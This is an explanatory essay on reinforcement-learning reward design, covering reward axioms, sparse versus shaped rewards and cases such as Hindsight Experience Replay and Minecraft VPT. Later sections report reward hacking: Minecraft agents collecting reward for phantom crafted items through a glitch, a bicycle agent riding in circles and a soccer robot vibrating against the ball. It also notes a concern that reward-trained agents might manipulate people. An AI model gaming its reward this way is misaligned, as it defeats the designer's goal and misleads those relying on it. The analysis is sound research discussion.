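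Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, which concerns time, and repair it by adding the first reward to the state, which is enough to produce the right behaviour. But the variance penalty also violates the independence axiom, which Abel and colleagues say rules out risk-sensitive goals. The agent prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1. If each is mixed with an equal chance of a total of 1, the preference reverses for k above 2, even when the agent remembers the first reward.

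The goal is hard to defend anyway, because an agent with a large variance penalty turns down reward to keep its totals equal. Always choosing 1 never gives a lower total than choosing the opposite, and half the time it gives a higher one.

It makes more sense to value each further gain a little less. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of preferring a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Taking the square root of the total produces this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble averages about 1.66. But the best choice then depends on what the agent already has. An agent that has collected 100 should gamble, because √105 is about 10.25 and the average of √100 and √111 is about 10.27.

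Skalse and Abate prove that, for a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, their returns generally differ only in scale and by an added constant. A designer therefore can't generally turn a return into its square root or logarithm by rewriting the reward. Some environments allow exceptions, but finding them takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward may fail elsewhere.

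The square-root goal still satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, because it gives every history a utility. It violates only the fifth axiom, and adding a running total to the state fixes this. The reward for each step is then the increase in the square root of that total.

If the discount can vary, one kind of caution needs no memory. Suppose a single can is worth 0.5, two cans are worth 0.75, three are worth 0.875, and so on towards 1. The designer can give a reward of 0.5 for each can and halve the value of all later rewards each time. Steps without a can leave later rewards unchanged. This agent prefers one certain can to an even chance of two or none, which is worth 0.375. Its goal satisfies all five axioms, and Skalse and Abate's result doesn't exclude it because they assume a fixed discount.

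People's choices can also violate independence, as in the Allais paradox, which Abel and colleagues cite. In a well-known version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both, so under independence anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

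In response to evidence of human irrationality, Bowling and colleagues argue that a goal is distinct from how somebody pursues it. This is a good reply if people change their choices once they see the inconsistency. But somebody who would bitterly regret gambling away a sure million may not want to change. The regret is then part of the outcome, and a history that includes it can have a lower utility than one without it.

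### Several objectives at once

Bowling and colleagues also mention a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. They require the reward to rank all the policies correctly, not just identify the best one.

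Take three driving styles and ignore energy:

| Style | Safety | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 1 |
| Brisk | 1 | 10 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |

If safety has weight w and punctuality has weight 1 − w, the cautious style scores 1 + 9w, the brisk style 10 − 9w and the balanced style 5. Either the cautious or the brisk style always scores at least 5.5, so no weighting selects the balanced one.

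Suppose the taxi company judges a taxi by the worse of its two scores. If it applies this rule to each trip, the balanced style wins with 5, because every cautious or brisk trip scores 1. If it applies the rule to averages, a taxi that tosses a coin between cautious and brisk driving wins, because it averages 5.5 on both measures. One passenger's cautious trip doesn't make another's brisk trip any safer, so the company probably wants to judge each trip. The per-trip rule assigns a utility to every history, so a reward can express it once the designer adds both running scores to the state. The rule for averages violates the independence axiom, so a reward can't express it even if the state includes more memory.

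Averages do sometimes seem to be what matters. A parent who has one concert ticket and cares equally about two children may prefer tossing a coin to simply giving the ticket to either child. The independence axiom implies that the toss can't be better than both of its possible outcomes. But a child who lost a fair toss has had a different experience from a child whom the parent passed over. If the history records how the parent decided, the preference no longer conflicts with the axiom.

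Strict priorities are another case. If safety always comes before punctuality, no gain in punctuality can make up for even a tiny loss of safety, which breaks continuity. The ranked list of rewards in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* can express this priority. A single reward can also put any finite set of policies in the same order if it gives safety a large enough weight. But the goal itself should be revised in this case, because every trip carries some risk and punctuality counts only between equally safe policies, so following the priority literally would keep the taxi in the garage.

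### Values with no common measure

Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of outcomes. Abel and colleagues question this with examples from the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on incomparable values. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Chang also notes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

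An agent that has to choose between justice and happiness may pick one without ranking it above the other, simply because it has to act. A designer who assigns a reward of 3 to one and 2 to the other has added a judgement that wasn't in the original goal.

Completeness is the weakest of the axioms as a claim about human values. Economists have worked without it since 1962, when Robert Aumann published a utility theory that drops it. A designer who wants to leave some options unranked could give the agent several rewards and have it refer a decision to a person when the rewards conflict. If the agent has to decide alone, somebody has to rank those options or leave the choice to chance. Abel and colleagues do not reject the reward hypothesis on these grounds, but they recommend knowing what a reward excludes and staying open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical formulas.

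### What the agent could still do

Some instructions concern what an agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must keep a way back open. They call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Suppose a robot goes through a door to collect a can. In one building, the door stays unlocked. In another, it locks behind the robot, and there is no other way back. Going through the door should be penalized only in the second building, but the robot's observations and actions are the same in both until it tries to return. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task, meaning one that depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does, has a suitable ordinary reward in each environment. But no single reward works in all environments unless the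 task depends on the environment only superficially.

The difficulty here comes from the assumption that only histories matter when comparing policies, which is not one of the five axioms. A robot that collects its can and never tries to return may have the same history in both buildings. Knowing about the lock would help it tell them apart, but remembering more of the past wouldn't.

This goal shouldn't be abandoned. Skalse and Abate point out that a robot trained in a simulation may face dangers that the simulation understates, so it is safer to avoid states from which a disaster is *possible*, not just the disaster itself. They also object to writing a separate reward for every building, because that requires listing all the states with a way back, which defeats the purpose of learning in an unknown environment.

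That objection is strong when a person has to write the list, but weaker when the agent learns a map, because a program can search the map for a route back and compute the penalty from the result. Many reinforcement learning methods learn a model and plan with it, which counts against Skalse and Abate's further claim that a method requiring a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning. The harder problem is that a penalty computed from a wrong map will also be wrong.

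### Other ways to state a goal

If a reward is too limited, a designer can look for a richer language for specifying goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 such languages. One language can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper proves whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

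No language was both far more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise. Several familiar ones turned out to have complementary gaps:

- *Linear temporal logic* states goals such as "never enter the stairwell" and scores a policy by its chance of making the statement true. A robot with a tiny chance of entering at each step will almost certainly do so eventually, so it scores 0, and a robot with no chance scores 1. A discounted reward can't reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes the return only slightly. But where nothing happens by chance, the logic can't rank three fixed policies from best to worst, because each either succeeds or fails.
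- *Average reward per step* over an endless run ignores anything that happens only at the beginning, however bad it is.
- *Reward machines* switch between reward functions as events happen. One could switch after the morning watering, which gives the reward a limited memory. They still can't express the jump in the stairwell example.

The language at the top of the hierarchy ranks all policies, which leaves the designer to do the agent's work of finding the best one. Some of the languages just below it need a separate reward function for every possible transition. With 20 states and 3 actions, that can mean 1,200 reward functions.

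Subramani and colleagues also doubt how much the most expressive languages add. When only finitely many trajectories are possible and only their probabilities matter, any ranking that a utility on whole trajectories can't express violates continuity or independence. Someone who accepts both axioms therefore has little reason to look beyond such utilities, though these can still depend on the entire history.

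The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current state, and assumes a fixed discount. Both restrictions matter for tasks that require memory. When policies can also use the past, reward machines can express some rankings of policies that languages far above them in the main hierarchy cannot.

### Is reward enough?

The best-known dispute about single rewards concerns a different hypothesis. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Unlike the reward hypothesis, this proposal is about the abilities an agent would develop while pursuing a single goal.

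"Reward is enough" mainly argues that a rich environment makes even a simple goal demanding. An agent that receives +1 for every round pebble might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a company. The paper's existing example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a sparse reward for wins and losses. AlphaZero developed openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

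Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that its defenders offer no specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair, because almost any ability can be described afterwards as useful for some reward. AlphaZero is specific evidence, but it comes from a game with a clear winner.

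In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of objectives misses some trade-offs, as with the balanced taxi, and that no single number can represent a strict priority. They were replying to Silver and colleagues, who had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list of length one.

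A defender of single rewards can answer much of this by adding memory to the state. If the designer knows how to judge a complete trip, the state can include the running scores, and the reward at each step can be the change in that judgement. This also works for diminishing returns. It doesn't work for rules about averages or for strict priorities over infinitely fine gradations, but the axioms seem most defensible for those goals.

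Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent that observes safety and punctuality separately can learn about both, even while only one matters. If the company changes its priorities, this agent can adapt almost immediately, whereas one that has seen only a combined score may have to start again. Silver and colleagues could answer that the agent can observe the separate scores, since they allow agents to learn from signals other than the reward. That seems right, but it means the single number leaves out useful information.

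Biology provides weaker support for a list of rewards. Vamplew and colleagues argue that no single signal could combine animals' separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait. But if the state includes how hungry and how badly hurt the animal is, one reward can give pain more weight in an emergency. The separate drives do show that evolution, which in their account optimises only reproductive fitness, produced animals with many objectives.

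The two papers are therefore less opposed than their titles suggest. A pebble-collecting agent might become highly intelligent even if no reward could express what its designer wanted. Vamplew and colleagues agree that one reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation, but warn that building a general AI around a single reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

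In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose computing rewards from measurements of the world and letting user feedback adjust how the measurements count. An agent helping somebody get fit might receive a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step count. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a powerful agent trained this way could have reason to deceive or manipulate people, and that nobody knows how to write a reward that prevents this. His objection is about choosing the reward, so giving the agent three separate rewards instead of one would not answer it.

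### Looking for a failure that no reward could prevent

Bowling and colleagues, Skalse and Abate, and Subramani and colleagues give theoretical results, and their counterexamples are constructed problems. None of them reports a trained system that failed because no reward could express its goal. Establishing such a case would require showing that neither a better reward nor a state with more information could have fixed the failure. Sutton and Barto's maze robot doesn't qualify, because a penalty of −1 per step gives faster escapes a higher return.

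Avoiding harmful side effects comes closest to being a goal that a single reward leaves out. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often describe this goal in modal terms, for instance as keeping options open. Suppose a robot breaks a vase on its way to a can. Its designer could have added a penalty for breaking that vase, so a suitable reward existed for that room. But the designer lacked a reward that would also protect the unfamiliar objects in the next room.

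The limits may matter more when a program learns the reward from people's judgements. Skalse and Abate point out that most such methods fit a Markov reward to the data, whether or not the judgements have that form. If passengers judge whole trips by the worse of two scores, a program that fits a weighted sum can favour an extreme driving style that the passengers dislike. A suitable reward may exist once the state includes the running scores, but the program can't find that reward if its designer has left the scores out. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the resulting losses could be.

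## Why keep knowledge of how to do a task out of the reward, and where can it go instead?

Designers usually know something about how to do the task they are setting, but Sutton and Barto advise against putting this knowledge into the reward. They call the reward a way to tell an agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A designer following this advice would not reward a chess program for winning the opponent's queen, even though they know it is good to do so. The advice is independent of the reward hypothesis, because even if every goal had a suitable reward, designers would still have to decide whether to add hints to that reward.

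### A chess program that takes too many pieces

Sutton and Barto would reward a chess program only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre. Suppose a designer instead gives the program +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0.1 for each point of material it takes, where a pawn counts as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

| Game | Result | Material | Return |
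|---|---|---|---|
| Loses after taking 30 points | −1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Wins after taking 5 points | +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wins after taking all 39 points | +1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

A win is worth 2 more than a loss, and 20 points of material are also worth 2, so the program earns more reward by losing whenever losing brings more than 20 extra points. For example, it earns more by losing with 30 points than by winning with 5.

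This flaw may not show against a weak opponent, because the program can capture every piece except the king and then give checkmate. A designer who tests it only against weak opponents sees a program that wins, if rather slowly. The flaw matters when a strong opponent forces the program to choose between capturing pieces and winning.

A smaller bonus only partly fixes the problem. At 0.02 per point, the opponent's whole army is worth 0.78, so every win scores higher than any draw or loss (unless the opponent promotes pawns, which adds material to take). But the program has to choose between chances of winning, and ten points of material are worth 0.2, the same as turning a loss into a win ten percent of the time. It would therefore choose a plan that wins 52% of the time and takes ten extra points of material over one that wins 60% of the time. With an even smaller bonus, the program would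 give up less of its chance of winning to take material, but the hint would also be weaker.

It isn't always obvious whether a reward expresses the goal or a way of reaching it. Sutton and Barto's examples include a robot that earns reward for forward motion and a robot arm that receives a small penalty for jerky movements. A reasonable test is whether the designer would still want the behavior if it didn't help with the rest of the task. Smooth movement passes if jerks wear out the motors. Forward motion passes if the robot's job is to walk, but not if its job is to reach a door behind it.

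### What the argument assumes

The chess argument assumes that the agent is good enough at collecting reward to find ways of achieving the subgoal without achieving the goal. A weak program can't plan a series of captures worth 30 points, and it may play better if the bonus teaches it that queens are valuable. The assumption is more likely to hold as agents improve, so a bonus that was harmless for one program may ruin a stronger one's play.

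It also assumes that an agent can achieve the subgoal at the goal's expense, as it can in chess. But in a maze where the only route to the exit goes through a door, a one-off reward for passing through the door gives the agent no reason to go anywhere else.

The advice also assumes that the designer can detect when the goal has been reached. The rules of chess define a win, but Sutton and Barto accept that the goals of a household robot are hard to translate into a reward. Any reward for such a robot is likely to be a proxy for those goals, so its designer can't follow the advice exactly.

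Finally, Sutton and Barto's advice assumes that the agent can learn from a reward for the goal alone, perhaps with help from knowledge the designer has put elsewhere. The two main objections to the advice concern this assumption.

### Rewards that an agent never finds

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of bits, like a row of switches. Each attempt begins with a random setting and a random target. Each action flips one switch, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the target. With 40 switches there are about a trillion settings, so an agent that starts out flipping switches at random almost never gets any reward but −1. A standard learning algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 settings, and failed beyond that.

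Success is even harder to reach by chance in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, note that a player already facing a tree must press the attack button for 60 consecutive steps, or three seconds, to collect one log. An agent that presses it with a 50% chance at each step will succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give winning the dungeon game NetHack as another example of a goal reached too rarely to learn from.

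Sutton and Barto write in their book that an agent with a sparse reward may wander aimlessly for long periods, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the "plateau problem" in 1961. They say that in practice, designers often find a reward by trial and error, adjusting it after watching what the agent does. Sutton and Barto understand why a designer would reward subgoals at this point, but warn that the agent may then never achieve the overall goal.

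The objection shows that rewarding only the goal is incomplete advice, because something has to bring the agent close enough to the goal to receive the reward, but it doesn't show that this has to be another reward.

### When the designer's goal makes a poor reward

The other objection is that even a reward the agent can find may not be the best one to give it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto) approaches this through evolution. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) quotes the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who ask why people value anything else if evolutionary success consists of having successful descendants. Part of the answer, according to Sutton and Barto, is that animals can't observe their own evolutionary fitness, so it can't serve as a reward to learn from. People can't directly assess the nutritional value of most foods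 either, and evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes instead.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a design problem with two separate functions. One is the designer's score F, which judges everything the agent does over its lifetime. The other is the reward r, from which the agent learns. The optimal reward is the one that makes the average of

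F(lifetime of an agent that learns from r)

as high as possible across the environments the agent might face. If the designer's own score is among the candidate rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than it. For an agent that always finds the best policy, it can't do better either. Any improvement has to come from the agent's limits, such as too little time, computing power or information.

With a discount factor of 0, the can-collecting robot waits forever once its battery is low and averages one can per step. If it gets a reward of 1.5 for recharging, it recharges whenever its battery is low, spends two-thirds of its time searching, and averages 1.33 cans per step. The designer doesn't care about recharging for its own sake, but rewarding it makes the robot collect more cans.

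Barto describes computer experiments on the same principle. A program searched possible reward functions, let simulated agents learn from each one in several environments, and scored the agents with a separate fitness function. Agents rewarded for exploration and play as well as basic needs such as eating could score higher than agents rewarded for basic needs alone, because they could later use what they had learned while playing. Barto expects evolved rewards to favour features that stay constant across environments. It makes sense to reward an animal for approaching the kind of place where food usually grows, but not for approaching one particular spot, which may be empty a generation later.

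This is a sound objection to the advice as a universal rule, but it gives little support to a designer who adds a bonus because it seems sensible. Solving the optimal reward problem requires a score for the true objective and many training runs to compare candidates. Sutton and Barto report that intuition wasn't always enough to find a good reward in such experiments, and that small details could matter a great deal. If the can-collecting robot could also recharge when its battery was already full, a recharging bonus of 2.5 instead of 1.5 would keep it on the charger permanently. The right reward also depends on the agent, since a far-sighted robot recharges at the right time without a bonus.

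### Initial values and initial policies

In a footnote, Sutton and Barto name two better places for prior knowledge: the initial value function and the initial policy.

A value function already does much of what designers want from a subgoal reward. Barto explains that in many learning methods, a rise in predicted return itself acts as a reward. His example is an early backgammon move that helps win the game much later. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned a value function that in effect rewarded such a move immediately. The program learned by itself which positions were promising, so nobody had to choose subgoals.

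A designer can give this process a head start by supplying a guess, v₀. In Sutton and Barto's version, the estimated value of a state s is

v(s) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

where x(s) is a list of the state's features and w is a list of weights that the agent learns. If all the weights start at zero, the first estimate is simply the designer's guess, and learning then corrects it.

For chess, the guess could be based on material. Suppose it gives a value of +0.6 to a position in which the program has just won a queen, but the queen was bait and the program always loses from there. If each loss moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards −1, it falls below zero after five games, and the program learns to leave the queen alone. A reward of 0.9 for taking the queen would still arrive in the sixth game and in the thousandth. (Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of added reward, has the same effect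 on learning as changing the initial values.)

Sutton and Barto caution that a guess at a state's value won't always speed up learning. A guess that is too low can be especially slow to correct, because an agent that avoids a state gets few chances to find out that the state is good.

An initial policy works more directly, by making useful behaviour likely from the start. If a Minecraft agent already tends to keep hitting trees, it will collect logs and be rewarded for them, and training can then strengthen the behaviour that produced them. The main risk is that the agent loses skills before they lead to reward. Training for one early reward can change the whole neural network, including the parts that would have been useful an hour into the game.

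### Demonstrations and easier tasks

An agent can get an initial policy by copying an expert. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a program learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. Reinforcement learning can then improve this policy, so the agent may eventually outperform the expert.

Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the expert's reward from the expert's behaviour. Sutton and Barto note that more than one reward always fits the behaviour. For example, a reward that is the same in every state makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's. The methods they discuss also require knowing how the environment works and solving the whole task repeatedly.

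A demonstration can be much smaller than this. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first couldn't train a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. They recorded a single state in which the gripper was already holding the box and started half of the training attempts from there. They later found that they didn't need the recorded state if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air.

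Mixing easy and hard targets in this way is a simple *curriculum*, a set of tasks that leads from easier ones to harder ones. A curriculum can help a great deal. Suppose a task has 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. If the agent instead starts just before the last choice, it needs two attempts on average to get it right. Once it has learned that choice, it starts one choice earlier, and so on. If one success is enough to learn each choice, the whole task takes about 40 attempts. The reward is the same throughout and comes only at the end. The designer supplies knowledge through the starting points, which requires being able to place the agent there.

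Sutton and Barto also recommend a method that temporarily changes the reward. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by rewarding rough approximations of a behaviour and then gradually demanding more. Sutton and Barto call this shaping and consider it particularly effective when rewards are sparse. It is compatible with their advice about chess because the early rewards, though given for things the designer doesn't ultimately want, are temporary. By the end of training, the agent is learning from the original reward, so a habit that is no longer rewarded should weaken.

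### Learning from a missed target

Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with sparse rewards by changing the goal after an attempt. They compare a failed attempt to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have gone in if the net had been a little further to the right.

For example, an agent might have to change a row of five switches from 00000 to 11011. If it ends at 01100, it has received −1 at every step and learned almost nothing. Hindsight Experience Replay stores this attempt unchanged, then stores a copy in which the target was 01100. The last step in the copy reaches the target, so its reward is 0. The agent receives the target as part of its input, so what it learns about reaching 01100 can help it reach other targets, including ones it has never reached.

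Rewriting the record is legitimate because the target affects which switches the agent chooses to flip, but not what happens when it flips them. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. With rewritten records, the algorithm that had failed beyond 13 switches easily handled 50.

The team then tried three tasks with the simulated robot arm: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target out of the arm's reach, and picking up a box. The reward was −1 at every step unless the object was close enough to the target. The learning algorithm solved none of the tasks without relabelled goals, but solved all three almost perfectly with them. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. Relabelling helped even when the target never changed.

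The team also ran the policy for picking up a box on a physical robot, where it succeeded in only two of its first five trials. The policy had trained on exact positions, while the real robot had to estimate them from a camera. After the team added small random errors to the positions in the simulation and retrained the policy, it succeeded in all five.

Relabelling still relies on knowledge from the designer, who has to provide a rule for deciding which goal a given state achieves. This is easy when the goal is a position on a table. Relabelling is much less useful in chess, where a program could relabel a lost game as a successful attempt to reach the final position, but would then be learning to reach positions in which it has lost. The method can also introduce a bias, according to *ARCHER* (2018), which proposes to counter it by giving relabelled experience larger rewards than real experience.

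### Sparse and shaped rewards in practice

The strongest evidence for Sutton and Barto's advice comes from board games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go in the same way, from the results of games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on methods specific to each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one general design could also be strong.

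Sutton and Barto describe the training of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. A neural network took the board position as input and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. For every move, the program used both to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, and the search usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. After 4.9 million games in about three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

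This result is also evidence about initial policies, because AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. The developers trained another network of the same design to predict human moves, using nearly 30 million positions. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day or so without any knowledge from experts.

AlphaZero's success only partly answers the problem of sparse rewards, because it had three advantages that a beginner in Minecraft lacks. Its reward came late, but it came in every game. It played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong and both sides had a real chance of winning from the start. It also knew the rules and could use search to look ahead.

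The best-known success for shaped rewards is OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Its developers rewarded progress during a match as well as victory, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the weights in an appendix. OpenAI Five shows that an agent rewarded for subgoals can still achieve the goal. But its victory doesn't show that the same system would have failed if rewarded only for winning, just as AlphaZero's victories don't show that a bonus for material would have hurt it.

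Andrychowicz and colleagues directly compared the robot arm's sparse reward with various rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. The arm failed at all three tasks with the distance-based rewards, whether or not goals were relabelled. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and encouraging the gripper to move towards the object did not help.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" suggests two reasons why its agents did worse with a shaped reward than with a sparse one. First, the shaped reward depends on how close the object is to the target at each step, while success depends only on whether the object is within a certain distance at the end. Second, the shaped reward penalizes clumsy attempts. Suppose a box lies 20 cm from its target and the reward is minus the squared distance in metres. Leaving the box alone earns −0.04 per step. If an untrained agent's push puts the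 box on the target half the time and leaves it 40 cm away the other half, pushing earns −0.08 per step on average. The agent does better by never touching the box, and some of the trained agents did learn to avoid it. Under a sparse reward of −1 for each step the box is off the target and 0 otherwise, leaving the box alone earns −1 per step and pushing it earns −0.5 on average, so pushing is better.

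This is good evidence against simple distance rewards for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show that sparse rewards are better in general. The sparse reward also failed without relabelled goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues also note that others had trained robot arms successfully with more complicated shaped rewards, including one with five carefully weighted terms for stacking bricks. In their view, designing such a reward takes a lot of task knowledge and may be little easier than programming the behaviour directly. *ARCHER* found a milder version of the same pattern. Its method learned from a shaped reward and did better than ordinary relabelling, but it ended up performing worse than it did with sparse rewards.

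These results all date from 2017 to 2019. Developers now often start with a model that has learned from a large amount of human data, then apply reinforcement learning, so most of the prior knowledge is in the initial policy. Dharna and colleagues write that such models generalise much better than agents trained from scratch. Rewards for intermediate progress remain common in games where success is too rare to learn from, and Dharna and colleagues think such proxies are often unavoidable. Many projects therefore combine a knowledgeable initial policy with a shaped reward.

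### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used this combination to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. A player has to collect logs, turn them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, smelt iron in a furnace to make an iron one, and then find diamonds deep underground. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent had ten minutes and used a mouse and keyboard, as people do.

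The initial policy came from online videos. Videos of Minecraft don't show which keys the player pressed, so the team paid people to play while it recorded their actions. The team used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The team then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a *foundation model* on the labeled video to imitate the players. It trained a second version, the *early-game model*, further on videos of players starting a new world.

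The reward covered every item on the way to the diamond pickaxe. A log was worth 1/8, a crafting table 1, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. To stop the agent from hoarding, Baker and colleagues capped how many of each item earned a reward, except for diamonds and diamond pickaxes. The capped items could earn at most 24 in total. The team recognised that this reward could mislead the agent. The fastest way to get stone, for example, is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but that leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs to make the stone pickaxe.

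To preserve the skills from the videos, the team also penalised the agent for departing from its initial policy. Where the agent had not yet learned which action was best, it would then act like a human player instead of at random. The penalty shrank steadily during training, so that the agent could eventually abandon human habits when doing so earned more reward.

The initial policy made a huge difference:

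| Start of training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random policy | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Foundation model | Reward of about 13; reached iron ore and furnaces but never smelted iron |
| Early-game model | Reward of about 25; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Early-game model, no penalty for departing from it | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

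The agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of games, though they made the diamond pickaxe more often, in 12% of games. The agent in the last row of the table clearly lost skills. While learning to collect logs, it apparently forgot how to do things that hadn't yet earned it any reward.

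In 2022, the team attributed the foundation model's weaker result to its being too unlikely to smelt iron even once, so it never discovered the reward for it. Dharna and colleagues gave a different account four years later. If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player can't use this phantom item, and the game doesn't count it as crafted. But the reward function checked only whether the item had appeared, so it gave the full reward. Agents that started from the foundation model learned to collect rewards this way. They couldn't make a real pickaxe with a phantom crafting table, and the researchers suspected that this was the main reason they got stuck.

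Agents that started from the early-game model had the same reward function and could have used the same glitch, but they didn't exploit it. The researchers attribute this to these agents already being better at making things properly. According to the 2022 figures, before any reinforcement learning, the foundation model made roughly one crafting table every five hours of play, and the early-game model made one about every two hours. A phantom table earns a reward of 1 but doesn't help the agent earn any others, while a real one makes most of the other rewards reachable. An agent that rarely makes real tables may find the glitch before it discovers this.

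The two accounts partly conflict. According to Dharna and colleagues, agents that started from the foundation model failed to learn even what they needed to make a pickaxe. But in the 2022 paper, such agents mined iron ore, which takes a real stone pickaxe. The accounts may describe different training runs, or the later one may exaggerate how early the agents got stuck. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is an author of both papers, so the later account comes partly from someone involved in the original work. It is very likely that the glitch existed and that some agents exploited it, but less certain that it explains the whole difference between the two starting points.

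The project probably needed its rewards for subgoals, which makes the case awkward for a strict reading of Sutton and Barto's advice. Even after training, the best agent made a diamond pickaxe in only one game out of 40, and the initial policy on its own never got close. But the subgoal rewards also made phantom crafting possible, since agents rewarded only for the diamond pickaxe would have had no reason to fake a crafting table. A better initial policy kept the agents away from the glitch, but to remove it, the team would have had to make the reward function check whether the agent had really crafted the item.

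## How does an added reward change what an agent learns?

An added reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour if the agent can collect it repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

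Circling was worthwhile because the program lost no points for moving away from the goal. If it earns one point for each metre it moves closer, a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings it about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and takes it the same distance away during the other half. Each lap therefore earns about 60 points and returns the program to where it started. If the goal is a kilometre away, 17 laps earn more than the 1,000 points for riding straight there, and the program can keep circling.

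Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed failures of this kind in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Another of their examples is a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe the robot as one that "vibrates" against the ball to touch it as often as possible and never tries to score. Parr gives no experimental details, so the bicycle case is better documented.

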